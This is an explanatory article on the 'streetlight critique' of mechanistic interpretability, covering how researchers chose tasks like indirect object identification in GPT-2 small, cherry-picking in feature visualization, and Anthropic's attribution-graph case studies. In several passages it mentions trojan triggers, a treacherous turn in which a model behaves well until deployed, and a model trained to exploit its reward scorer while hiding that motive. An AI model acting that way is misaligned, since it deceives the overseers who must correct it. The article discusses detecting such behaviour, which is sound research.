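# The Streetlight Critique of Mechanistic Interpretability Case Studies

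## What is the streetlight critique?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of the computations inside it. Its best-known results are case studies, detailed explanations of how one model performs one task. The streetlight critique is the objection that researchers picked those tasks because they were easy to explain, and that the results are therefore a poor guide to the behaviours that matter most for AI safety.

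The name comes from a joke. A policeman finds a drunk man looking for his keys under a streetlight and helps him search. After a few minutes, the policeman asks whether he is sure he dropped them there. The man says no, he lost them in the park, but this is where the light is. In *Joke*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, the quotation researcher O'Toole (2013) traced the story back to the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924. In that version, a man on his hands and knees in Copley Square is looking for a two-dollar bill he lost on Atlantic Avenue. In an undated Persian tale, Nasreddin, a figure of Islamic folklore, loses a ring in a dark room and looks for it in the yard.

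In 1964 the philosopher Abraham Kaplan used the joke to criticise social science. He thought "the principle of the drunkard's search" spoiled much of the work in the behavioural sciences, as did the "law of the instrument", the tendency to apply a familiar tool to everything. Searching where it is easiest to look, instead of where the thing sought is likely to be, is now usually called the streetlight effect. Some people tell the joke without meaning it as a criticism. Noam Chomsky used it to describe how science has to work, since science can only look where there is light. 4gravitons' *In Defense of the Streetlight* (2019), a post on a physics blog, points out that scientists, unlike drunks, can build equipment for searching in the dark.

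### How a circuit study works

Most of the disputed case studies concern transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large review of the field, describes the residual stream as a shared channel where each component gets its input and adds its output. Attention heads mainly move information between positions in the text, for instance from a name early in a sentence to the place where the model has to predict the next word. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform the information at each position separately and often supply stored facts.

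Because every component adds to the stream, its contents after *n* layers are a plain sum, leaving aside some rescaling:

*h*ₙ = *h*₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + … + (Attnₙ + MLPₙ)

Here *h*₀ is the input in numerical form, each Attn term is the output of one layer's attention heads, and each MLP term is the output of one layer's MLP. A researcher can remove or replace one term and see how this affects the answer, which makes transformers unusually convenient to analyze.

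A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. Researchers sometimes trace how a model arrived at one answer to one prompt. In the classic kind of study, they look for the smallest circuit that reproduces an ability across a set of prompts.

1. Define the task. The researcher writes a set of prompts with known right answers and chooses a score. For "The capital of France is", the score might be how strongly the model prefers "Paris" to "Rome".
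2. Split the model into parts, usually attention heads and MLP layers, sometimes finer units.
3. Find the parts that matter. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on "The capital of Italy is", saves the activation (the numerical output) of one head, and inserts it in place of the same head's activation during the run on France. If the answer swings towards Rome, that head carries information about the country. Ablation is blunter. The researcher switches a component off, often by replacing its activation with an average over many prompts, and measures how far the score falls.
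4. Describe what each part does, for example "this head copies the name of the country to the last position".
5. Validate the description. A common test is to ablate everything outside the proposed circuit. Faithfulness is how closely the circuit then reproduces the behaviour of the whole model. If the full model prefers "Paris" by 4 points and the circuit alone prefers it by 3, one usual way of scoring gives 75%.

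Much depends on the choice of task. Patching works best with pairs of prompts that differ in one known respect, and scoring requires a clearly correct answer. As Barez and colleagues point out, most current methods for finding circuits explain why a model produced one specific token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to analyse. Validation also depends on the prompts. A circuit with 75% faithfulness on one set of sentences about capital cities might do worse on a differently worded question. The choice of prompts can also distort ablation results. Researchers studying one well-known circuit found that an average over prompts from their own task still carried some of the information they meant to remove, so heads that mattered appeared unimportant.

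The method is therefore part of what makes some behaviours easier to study than others. Someone who wants a clean result from these techniques has good reason to pick a short task with a fixed form and a single right answer, regardless of which behaviour they most want to understand.

### Three claims under one name

"Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", a 2025 review by more than twenty researchers, argues that successful circuit studies are misleading about how hard it would be to explain an arbitrary task, because researchers chose tasks that were simple to define and study.

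The critique is about selection, and it can apply even if all the work was done well. Suppose only 5 in every 100 of a model's behaviours have an explanation that a person could find and follow, and researchers are good at guessing which ones. They will publish five convincing papers. If 95 in every 100 had such an explanation, the same five papers might well have come out first. Someone who reads only those papers cannot tell which situation they are in. Cherry-picking, which means presenting the best examples as if they were typical, is a separate fault, because a study can report all its results and still concern an unusually easy task.

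People who invoke the streetlight often mean more than this, however. There are at least three claims in play:

- The studied cases are unrepresentative. A behaviour drawn at random from the same model would usually be harder to explain.
- The methods will not carry over. Techniques that worked on the studied cases will fail, or cost too much, on larger models and messier behaviours.
- The explained behaviours do not matter for safety. Even a complete and correct account of them would leave the dangerous possibilities open.

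Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. Refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests, could be an example. Barez and colleagues discuss work that identified a single direction in the residual stream that researchers can use to push a model towards or away from refusing, though they warn that this direction may not fully capture how the model represents refusal. If very few behaviours can be controlled this simply, refusal would be an unrepresentative case, but it would still bear on safety, and the same technique might also work in much larger models.

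A team could pick behaviours at random from everything a small model does, including refusal, and manage to explain most of them. The streetlight critique would not apply to this team, but its methods could still fail on a model a thousand times larger, because the relevant computation is spread over too many components or because each explanation takes too many months of skilled work. Barez and colleagues list both problems among the field's current limits.

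Or suppose that arithmetic turns out to be about as hard to explain as the average behaviour, and that the tools used to explain it also work in the largest models. A perfect account of how a model adds two numbers would still provide no evidence about whether the model conceals its goals. In this case, researchers chose the wrong behaviour to study, and they could fix that by studying a different one.

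A critic who argues that unrepresentative cases cast doubt on the methods must also assume that hard behaviours differ from easy ones in kind, not just in the amount of work they take. There is some reason to think they do. A much-discussed 2022 circuit study argued that a task with discrete steps is more likely to produce a circuit with discrete components, and suggested that most of what language models do probably consists of many correlations and rules of thumb spread across the network. If so, a technique for finding a handful of important heads will often fail because no such handful exists. Otherwise, the easy tasks may simply be the ones that researchers studied first.

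The step from "the methods will not carry over" to "none of this will help with safety" also needs support, because it assumes that the dangerous behaviours are among the hard ones. They may be, but we can't infer that from the difficulty of the average behaviour. Deception could leave as simple a trace as refusal does, or it could be much harder to interpret than average.

### What would count as mattering for safety

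Critics are concerned about failures that ordinary testing is likely to miss. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper gives two examples. One is a trojan, a hidden flaw that makes a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in its input. The other is a treacherous turn, in which a model behaves well until it detects that its developers have released it for real use. Casper argues that developers who can see only inputs and outputs have almost no chance of catching either before release.

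If a trigger is five tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible triggers, so a tester who tries a billion of them covers a negligible fraction. A treacherous turn is harder to test for in one respect, because the model would be reacting to signs of the test itself. Looking inside the model might avoid both problems, which is a large part of why people concerned with AI safety took up mechanistic interpretability.

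Barez and colleagues draw a similar boundary. They think mechanistic analysis is most necessary for identifying intentions that a model's outputs do not reveal, for verifying that a model lacks a capability (behavioural tests can only confirm that it has one), and for guarantees that must hold beyond the inputs tested. They also set a fairly demanding standard of evidence. A probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, may flag deceptive reasoning, but researchers then have to intervene on the model to find out whether the result is a false positive.

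A result that clearly mattered for safety would therefore be the discovery of deception, a hidden goal or an implanted trigger in a capable model. A model too weak to form a plan has no plan to hide, so studying it can test a tool but cannot uncover the behavior the tool is meant to detect. Many of the case studies used small models and would have had this limit however well the researchers had chosen their tasks.

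### How the phrase entered the field

Practitioners brought the streetlight metaphor into this debate when describing their own work. In 2022 a team associated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, traced a circuit that GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, uses to pick the right name to finish sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". In a post about their paper, they called this kind of research "streetlight interpretability". They said that they and others try to interpret tasks where they expect to succeed, and that their own task was probably unrepresentative both of how easy interpretability is in general and of the behaviours one might want to understand.

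That admission is frank but narrower than later critics would claim. The team did not concede that their methods would fail elsewhere. They had chosen a real language model over a toy one (a small network studied because it is easy to analyse) partly because lessons from it seemed somewhat more likely to hold in bigger and more capable systems.

In 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, used the same phrase as a criticism. Casper wrote that much of the field's progress had come from streetlight projects, often with cherry-picked models and tasks. Casper also raised the worry about transfer explicitly, writing that if the field continued this way, it might never produce methods that keep up with the most advanced AI. Another complaint, made from an engineer's point of view, was that mechanistic interpretability had no big wins and hardly any tools that could compete on real problems.

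The 2025 review, co-written by Casper and one of the researchers behind the GPT-2 circuit, lists the objection among the field's unsolved problems. Its wording is closer to the 2022 admission than to Casper's warning, since it concerns how hard an arbitrary task would be and does not predict that the methods will fail. The 2026 review by Barez and colleagues takes a similar view of the wider difficulties. Explanations are often incomplete and scale poorly, and a correct explanation does not by itself give reliable control over a model, but the review treats these problems as "open challenges but not fundamental barriers".

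## How did researchers choose the circuits they explained?

### The circuit for indirect objects

Most earlier circuit studies had dealt with simple behaviours in small models. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small handles a piece of ordinary English. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The team named this task indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object. The researchers themselves called this work streetlight interpretability. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), the IOI circuit had become the most studied circuit in any language model by 2024.

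The team generated its sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. The main measure was the logit difference, the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names. It averaged 3.56, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

A person could solve every one of these sentences with a short procedure:

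1. List the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Cross out any name that occurs twice, which removes John.
3. Say the name that is left.

Wang and colleagues argued that GPT-2 small does roughly this. They found the parts responsible by working backwards from the output with path patching, a narrower form of activation patching that replaces only the signal passing from one head to another. They took the replacement signal from a matching sentence about three unrelated people.

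In the last step, three Name Mover Heads attend to the names in the sentence and copy the one they attend to most. This is usually Mary, because four S-Inhibition Heads steer them away from John, the subject. The S-Inhibition Heads depend on Duplicate Token Heads, which respond to the second "John" and signal that the name has appeared before. Much of the information passed between these heads is the position of the first "John", which matters more than the name itself.

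Four more classes complete the circuit. Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads together provide a second way to detect the repeated name. Negative Name Mover Heads push against the right answer, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes. The team found the fourth class, Backup Name Mover Heads, by accident. When they switched off all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads had taken over the copying. The class consists of the eight most influential of these.

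The circuit has 26 heads in 7 classes. The paper describes it as 1.1% of the model, but this figure counts each head separately at each position in the sentence. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so the circuit contains 18% of them.

The team did not study the MLP layers. They could remove any one of these except the first without much damage, but when they removed all the later ones together, the model could no longer do the task. The task therefore depends on something in those layers that the paper does not explain. The paper also describes what the attention heads do, but mostly does not explain how their weights produce that behavior.

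### Why they picked this task

The paper's introduction explains the choice in one sentence, saying that the task is linguistically meaningful and has an interpretable algorithm. The team's companion post discusses the choice more openly. It describes picking the task as a large part of the work and says they chose IOI mainly because it was crisp and algorithmic, and so easier to interpret. They expected an algorithmic task to come from a single circuit, whereas a looser habit of speech might come from a collection of circuits. Even with IOI, they suspected that the model used slightly different circuits for the 15 templates, because the logit difference varied by about 40% between sentences and they could not identify why.

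However, the team chose a model that was harder to explain. They could have explained a toy model more fully, but they wanted lessons that might carry over to bigger models and hoped to find out whether interpreting large language models was hopeless.

Later work suggests that this choice mattered. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) trained tiny transformers from scratch on a symbolic version of IOI. One layer with two heads and no MLP was enough for perfect accuracy, so the task itself does not require anything like 26 heads. A study of a toy model built for the task would probably have missed the backup heads and the heads that work against the right answer, which were among the GPT-2 team's more surprising findings.

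### Redwood's search for more behaviours

Shortly before the IOI paper came out, Redwood Research asked the public for more tasks of the same kind. Its post, *Help out Redwood Research's interpretability team by finding heuristics implemented by GPT-2*, set three conditions:

- The task occurs in the model's training text. Ideally, a search pattern could pull out every instance.
- A simple heuristic solves it. For IOI this is "fill in the name that appeared only once so far". The gold standard was a heuristic that someone could write as a Python function.
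- GPT-2 small already follows the heuristic. The post described this 117-million-parameter model as "frankly not that good at most things", and asked only that its output correlate with the expected answer.

Redwood's own list began with induction (expecting B after A because "A B" appeared earlier) and acronyms, such as completing "Big Government Agency (" with "BGA". These two fitted the conditions best. The list also included IOI, although it is hard to search for in training text. Other entries were guessing an email address from a name and an employer, making a verb agree with a distant subject ("the keys to the cabinet are"), and continuing a series of citation numbers. Redwood also listed some variations, such as IOI with more than two people, or working out a surname from a relative's name. It was less interested in closing brackets, docstrings (the descriptions programmers write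 inside their code), and close copies of known examples.

The first condition partly counters the streetlight problem, because it excludes puzzles that nobody would write outside a laboratory. The second makes the problem worse, because a researcher who can write the task as a Python function knows what kind of answer to look for before opening the model. Casper argued in 2023 that such tasks give researchers an unrealistic advantage. People use neural networks for problems they cannot program by hand, so Casper expected the dangerous failures of advanced systems to have less obvious causes.

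The team knew which pieces to look for from the three-step procedure for IOI, although nothing in that procedure would lead anyone to expect position pointers or backup heads. A researcher studying deception in a capable model might have no such outline.

None of the conditions concerned safety, though Redwood Research had a distant safety purpose in mind. It was also planning REMIX, a month-long programme in the winter of 2022–23 in which a larger group would do studies like the IOI one. In its description of the programme, Redwood hoped that mature methods would one day catch a model that behaves well in training only in order to deceive. It also wrote that "almost no interesting behaviors" of machine-learning models had an explanation yet. The small tasks were a way to get practice and develop tools.

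### How much the circuit explains

If researchers choose a task because it is easy, we would hope for a nearly complete explanation. In the first test, Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit, and the logit difference fell only from 3.56 to about 3.10, a faithfulness of 87%. But a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads scored about as well, so a high score on this test does not show that a circuit is complete.

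They therefore added a harder test. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, then removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should damage both equally. This held for heads chosen at random. But when the team searched for the sets of heads that would produce the largest gap, they found some whose removal left the circuit and the full model up to 3.09 points apart. That gap was nearly as large as the original effect, and the team reported it as a failure.

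One of the team later applied causal scrubbing, a stricter method that replaces everything that is irrelevant according to an explanation and checks whether the behaviour remains. The first version did not alter the MLP layers, since the paper made no claim about them, and it preserved about 50% of the original logit difference. The second kept only direct connections between the heads inside the circuit, and preserved 22%. Results varied greatly between sentences in both versions. The 50% figure is the fairer measure of the paper's claim, and it is well below 87%.

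Miller and colleagues then tested how much the 87% depended on how the team had measured it. They identified six choices that any ablation requires, such as whether to cut a whole component or only a connection between two components, and whether to replace an activation with an average or with its value on another input. Different choices gave substantially different IOI scores. The version that best matched the IOI team's description of the circuit gave a median score well over 100%, meaning the circuit's output alone favored the right name more strongly than the whole model's did.

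Results also varied widely between prompts, which the average didn't show. For example, a circuit that recovered 180% of the effect on half the sentences and 20% on the other half would average 100% without matching the model on any sentence. The real results were less regular, and a few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual inputs. They found similar problems in two other circuits.

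They also argued that some of these choices have no correct answer. Replacing a head's output with zeros removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the components that compute it. An average over similar sentences keeps that information, so the circuit only needs the components that determine which name comes next. Researchers who choose an ablation method therefore also choose part of the task, often without saying so.

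Even a partial understanding of the circuit helped researchers predict the model's errors. If the model picks the name that occurs only once, repeating the correct name should cause mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. The rate was only 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John, so the added length did not cause the errors. One of the researchers came up with this test in about an hour. The team acknowledged that someone could have found it without knowing the circuit, and they did not fully understand what the attention heads were doing on the altered sentences.

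Conversely, Casper found a sentence that the model gets right and the three-step procedure gets wrong. In it, Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives roller skates to someone. The procedure gives "Alice" because Bob and Charlie each occur twice, while GPT-2 small predicts "Charlie". The study therefore partly explains how the model handles 15 sentence templates, but not how it identifies indirect objects in English.

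### The tasks that followed

Several of the best-known later circuits came from the same group of researchers and met similar conditions. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. Hanna and Liu did the work in REMIX, and Variengien had been on the IOI team. The three chose GPT-2 small because it was small enough to analyze in great detail, then designed a task simple enough for it to perform. They left out start years such as 1700, which are encoded as a single token.

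Their circuit recovered 89.5% of the model's performance, and MLP layers did the central computation. The team also wanted a task with many acceptable answers, unlike IOI, which has one. They picked an easy task, but they used it to study a part of the network that the earlier study had not examined.

The docstring circuit came from a more systematic search. The researchers took a toy model with four attention layers and scanned a collection of Python code for places where it did much better than a three-layer version. They chose the clearest case, which was predicting which argument of a function a docstring would describe next. The model seemed to have at least two ways of doing this, so they altered the prompts to block all but one. Their circuit recovered at most half of the model's performance on the altered task. Scanning real code reduces the influence of researchers' hunches about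 what will be easy, but choosing the clearest case still favors tasks that are easier to explain.

*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) describes a circuit for acronyms, one of Redwood's two best-fitting tasks. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT‑2* (2025) covers a relative of the agreement task. The model has to choose "walks" after "Alice" and "walk" after "Alice and Bob". A small fraction of the network was enough for the basic version, but more complex sentences needed substantially more. In *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, Gould, Ho and colleagues, supervised by another member of the IOI team, studied prompts like "If today is Monday, tomorrow is" and found that two attention heads were mostly responsible for the model's answers.

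Newcomers got similar advice. *Circuits in the wild*, a community copy of interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's list of open problems, invites readers to pick a behaviour to study in code-writing models and adds that "algorithmic flavored tasks should be easiest".

Existing research on a task gives researchers another reason to choose it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies GPT-2 small on IOI again, more than three years after the first study. Its researchers chose the task because the answer is a single token and easy to score, the templates vary in controlled ways, and they could compare their findings with earlier work on the circuit. These are sensible reasons for any one team, but if most teams reason this way, the field learns more and more about the same few behaviours.

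Tasks that a short program could solve were common in circuit research but not universal, judging by a table in which Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier works. The table allows only a rough tally, since they did not intend it as a census. Three of the works studied such tasks: IOI, greater-than and docstrings. Another three studied gender bias and the recall of facts, including facts about athletes. A short program could not identify an athlete's sport without a list to look it up in, and people outside interpretability care about gender bias. The remaining work introduced an automated search method.

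### Undisclosed choices

Besides objecting that the tasks were easy, Casper wrote that several leading papers, including the IOI paper, did not explain how they had selected their tasks, and that some of the results could therefore amount to p-hacking. In statistics, p-hacking means trying many analyses and reporting only the ones that give a significant result. The equivalent here would be to examine twenty behaviours, find a neat mechanism in one, and publish that one without mentioning the other nineteen.

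A small case shows how this could happen without bad faith. *We found an neuron in GPT-2* studies how the model decides between "a" and "an" before it has produced the next word. The researchers struggled to find a prompt that would make GPT-2 small say "an", so they gave up and switched to GPT-2 Large, where they found a single neuron that was crucial for predicting the word. Casper, commenting as scasper, asked how they had picked the task and suggested that it might be a product of p-hacking. One of them replied that there had not been much reason for the choice. It was the first thing they had looked at, in a project that began at a 48-hour hackathon, and they kept going because they were excited to see a mechanism made of one neuron.

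By that account they tried only one task, so they did not p-hack in the usual sense. But they might well have stopped if the mechanism had been messy. If many teams did the same, readers would see only the successes, even though every team behaved honestly.

The comparison with p-hacking is limited because p-hacked findings are often false, while a circuit can be real even if its discoverers rejected nineteen other tasks first. The selection mainly distorts what readers conclude about the other nineteen. Casper also worried that a large network contains so many possible subnetworks that researchers can find one to perform almost any task, whether or not the model uses it. Ablations on the full model offer some protection against this. Casper praised the IOI team's ablations and thought all the criticized papers made fairly compelling cases for their mechanisms.

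Months before Casper wrote, the IOI team explained in a companion post why it chose the task and in which direction the choice was likely to bias the result. This answers part of the charge, and it is unfair to say the team hid its reasons. However, someone who read only the paper's introduction would have missed the warning. The team also did not report in the post how many other tasks it had tried and dropped, which a reader would need to know to judge how lucky or unusual the success was.

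Redwood's public call named candidate behaviours before most of them had been studied, so anyone can check which ones now have a circuit. Induction, IOI, acronyms and a version of verb agreement do. But the call did not record failed attempts. If a listed behaviour has no published circuit, several people may have tried and failed to find one, or no one may have been interested enough to try.

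## Do published demonstrations show typical results or the best ones?

In a 2023 critique, Casper also accused interpretability researchers of cherry-picking. The main examples came from research on image models by Chris Olah and others, which inspired much of the later circuit work. Casper saw a case for opening a paper with its best picture, and admitted to doing so, but objected to papers that build their whole argument from a series of chosen examples without a systematic test.

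### Clear pictures and neat circuits

*Feature Visualization* (2017) explains how to make a picture of what a neuron in an image classifier responds to. The researcher starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. Some of the images are easy to describe, including those on the article's cover. Casper asked readers to compare them with random examples from OpenAI Microscope, an online collection of such images, and reproduced a few from a deep layer of the network Inception-v4. These were less clear, and Casper, who often works with feature visualisations, called them typical.

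The comparison is only suggestive, because the 2017 article used GoogLeNet, an older relative of Inception-v4, and differences in network and layer depth may explain some of the gap. The article was also fairly open about selection. One caption reads "hand-picked for interpretability", and *Feature Visualization — Appendix* lets readers browse every unit in nine layers.

Casper also picked out a single neuron that, according to the article, responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. Casper thought the cars looked more like pool tables. When Olah and others described the same neuron in 2020, they listed cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, but not foxes. These descriptions overlap, but a handful of striking images evidently allowed more than one interpretation.

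The article had checked its reading of this neuron against ordinary photographs that activate it. Casper asked why researchers shouldn't just use the photographs. The article argues that photographs don't separate what causes a neuron to respond from what merely tends to appear alongside the cause. Another of its neurons seemed at first to detect the tops of dogs' heads. A more varied set of synthetic images suggested that it mostly responded to fur, and one of the photographs that activated it showed a spoon of similar colour and texture. When a commenter raised the argument about causes, Casper accepted that synthetic images can add something to photographs, but still wanted a test on a concrete task.

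In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images for one unit of a neural network, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Without reference images, the ten participants in the first experiment were right close to 50% of the time, as expected from guessing. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs, which served as the baseline. Their correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs than with synthetic images. A second experiment with 23 people gave similar results.

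The same study gives less support to the charge of cherry-picking. It compared units chosen for being easy to interpret, most of them highlighted in the 2017 article, with units chosen at random. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked units, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ten participants are too few to rule out a moderate difference, and the test used only photographs with very high or very low activations, which makes any unit look as easy to interpret as possible. Still, the synthetic images seem to have been useful for ordinary units as well as the showcased ones, although a simpler method worked better.

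Casper's other main target was *Zoom In*, an essay about circuits by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020). They traced how curve-detecting neurons get their input from simpler detectors of lines and curves, and presented several more circuits of this kind. Casper objected that they had picked a few subnetworks out of a vast number and told a story about each, without correcting for testing many hypotheses.

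If a researcher tests 20 false ideas, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each idea when they test many. A layer of only 100 neurons contains more than 75 million different groups of five, so a few could easily look meaningful by chance.

For curve detectors, at least, Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments that relied on much more than how the neurons looked. They rotated photographs and found that as one detector stopped responding, the next one started. They also set the weights of a small network by hand, following their own account of the algorithm, and it behaved much like the original. An accidental pattern would be unlikely to pass all of these tests. Their claim that the typical neuron is understandable is harder to check, because it rests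 on thousands of hours of the team's experience and the essay gives no count of understandable neurons. They called their main claims deliberately speculative and warned that their examples might give "an overly rosy picture", since some neurons respond to several unrelated things.

Casper conceded much of this, agreeing that the circuit diagrams made "a great hypothesis" and that follow-up work on curve detectors left little room for plausible doubt. Casper argued that exploratory research should continue but should not make up most of the field's effort, and that persuasive examples are not enough for work meant to protect people. Casper also worried that if researchers judge methods by their best results, they will tend to develop methods that do well in the best case, while safety depends more on the average or worst case.

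### Patterns that vanish on new data

Casper cited a result that shows how an explanation can look convincing and still fail. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activated one neuron in the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events. The top sentences from a collection of novels described people taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase.

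A researcher with only the Quora data would have seen what looked like a "song meaning" neuron. To see how common this was, the team gave two annotators sets of ten sentences without telling them whether a set contained the sentences that most activated a neuron or a random selection. For randomly chosen neurons, both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets, compared with 14% for random sentences. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Random combinations of neurons looked meaningful just as often as single neurons did.

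Bolukbasi and colleagues think this happens partly because BERT represents similar sentences in similar ways. The ten sentences that activate a neuron most in one dataset often have similar representations, so they share a topic whether or not the neuron encodes it. Each dataset also covers only a narrow part of English. They advise testing an explanation on several datasets.

Since the team picked its neurons at random, cherry-picking cannot explain the result. But a random sample only shows how often a method produces explanations that people find convincing. If their standard is too low, that rate can be high even when the method doesn't work.

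### Selection before and after the attempt

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model has 1,000 behaviours, of which 100 are crisp, like picking the right name in the GPT-2 study, and 900 are diffuse. A method can explain 60% of the crisp behaviours and 5% of the diffuse ones. It succeeds on 60 crisp behaviours and 45 diffuse ones, so its true success rate is 10.5%. The rate that readers see also depends on how researchers select which behaviours to attempt and which results to publish.

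| What researchers attempt | Success rate if they publish every attempt | Success rate if they publish only successes |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours drawn at random | 10.5% | 100% |
| Crisp behaviours only | 60% | 100% |

The streetlight critique alleges that researchers select before the attempt, by trying only crisp behaviours, whereas cherry-picking means leaving out failures afterwards. If a team that studied only crisp behaviours published all its failures, readers would learn that its success rate was 60%, not 100%. They still couldn't work out the overall rate of 10.5%, because nobody had tried the diffuse behaviours.

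Leaving out failures can also make researchers seem to prefer easy problems when they don't. If they chose behaviours at random and published only their successes, 57% of their papers would be about crisp behaviours, even though only 10% of the model's behaviours are crisp.

Suppose instead that the method never explains a diffuse behaviour, and that the 5% is how often it produces a convincing but false account. Researchers who drew behaviours at random and published their apparent successes would then be wrong in 45 papers out of 105, or 43%. A team that studied only crisp behaviours would avoid these errors. One argument for choosing easy cases is therefore that it may make individual findings more trustworthy, even though it makes them less representative.

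### What Anthropic disclosed about its case studies

Few interpretability papers give enough information to estimate either kind of selection. Two papers that Anthropic published in March 2025 give more than most. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method. The researchers train a replacement model, in which a large set of features stands in for the original model's MLP layers. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as "Texas" or "say a capital". For a given prompt, the researchers then draw an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features influenced other features and the output.

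*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". The graph suggested that the model first works out "Texas" and then combines this with "capital", and that there is also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. The team tested this on the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating California ones, and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

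"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" presents successful case studies, including ones on rhyming poems, arithmetic and refusals. The researchers call these cases "undoubtedly a biased sample", shaped by what their tools can detect. They report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", and that there were many other behaviours they could not satisfactorily describe. Even in the successful cases, they write, their account covers only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

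The "about a quarter" figure is valuable but hard to interpret, because the paper does not say how many prompts the team tried, how it chose them, or what made an insight satisfying. In terms of the invented example, the figure largely corrects for selecting results after the attempts, but the effect of selecting prompts beforehand remains unknown. The success rate on random prompts could be lower if the researchers tended to try prompts they expected to work, or higher if they were drawn to unusual behaviours that are harder to explain.

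The individual studies contain similar disclosures. In the best-known one, Claude appears to choose a rhyming word such as "rabbit" before it starts writing the line that ends with it. The team found features for planned words in about half of the poems it studied. Claude may not always plan, or the replacement model may lack features for some of the planned words. The evidence doesn't settle which, so it's unclear whether Claude planned its rhymes in the other poems.

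Ameisen and colleagues also report a more systematic measurement on a smaller, 18-layer research model. They randomly sampled prompts and, to filter out "boring" tokens, kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Their largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of these prompts. The sampling protects this figure from cherry-picking, but the figure measures how often the two models agree on a token, not how often a person could understand the resulting graph.

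Lindsey and colleagues emphasize case studies because they believe qualitative investigations are ultimately the best way to judge a method, just as a microscope's usefulness depends on the discoveries it makes possible. They refer readers to the companion paper for systematic evaluation. They describe their examples as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in at least some contexts.

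The defence is a good one for claims of that kind, because a single well-tested poem is enough to show that a language model can plan ahead, however many other poems the researchers discarded. They also fixed their labels and groupings of features before measuring the effects of their interventions. They did not preregister their hypotheses (publish them before doing the work) or run a blinded comparison, so their claim that the graphs revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed is, as they acknowledge, their own impression.

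The comparison to the microscope is less reassuring than it may seem. Olah and colleagues, who also use it, recall three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form somewhat like crystals, was badly wrong. Schwann had made real discoveries with a good instrument, but no one could tell from that which of the three claims to believe.

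The defence is also little help to someone deciding whether to rely on the method. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one model in ten has a hidden goal, and that attribution graphs would reveal it in a quarter of those models, with no false alarms. If a search finds nothing, the probability of a hidden goal falls only from 10% to about 7.7%. Lindsey and colleagues likewise write that a failure to find problems would be weak evidence that a model is safe, because there is a significant chance that the method missed them.

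One of their cases does involve a hidden goal. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to keep this motive secret. The team found a feature for these flaws that was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the dialogue format. This striking result matters for safety, so not every chosen example was a harmless puzzle. But the team already knew the goal, which made it much easier to recognise a related feature.

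### How the analyst's choices shape the result

Researchers can also select among analyses of the same task, for example by trying several metrics and stopping when one gives a neat answer.

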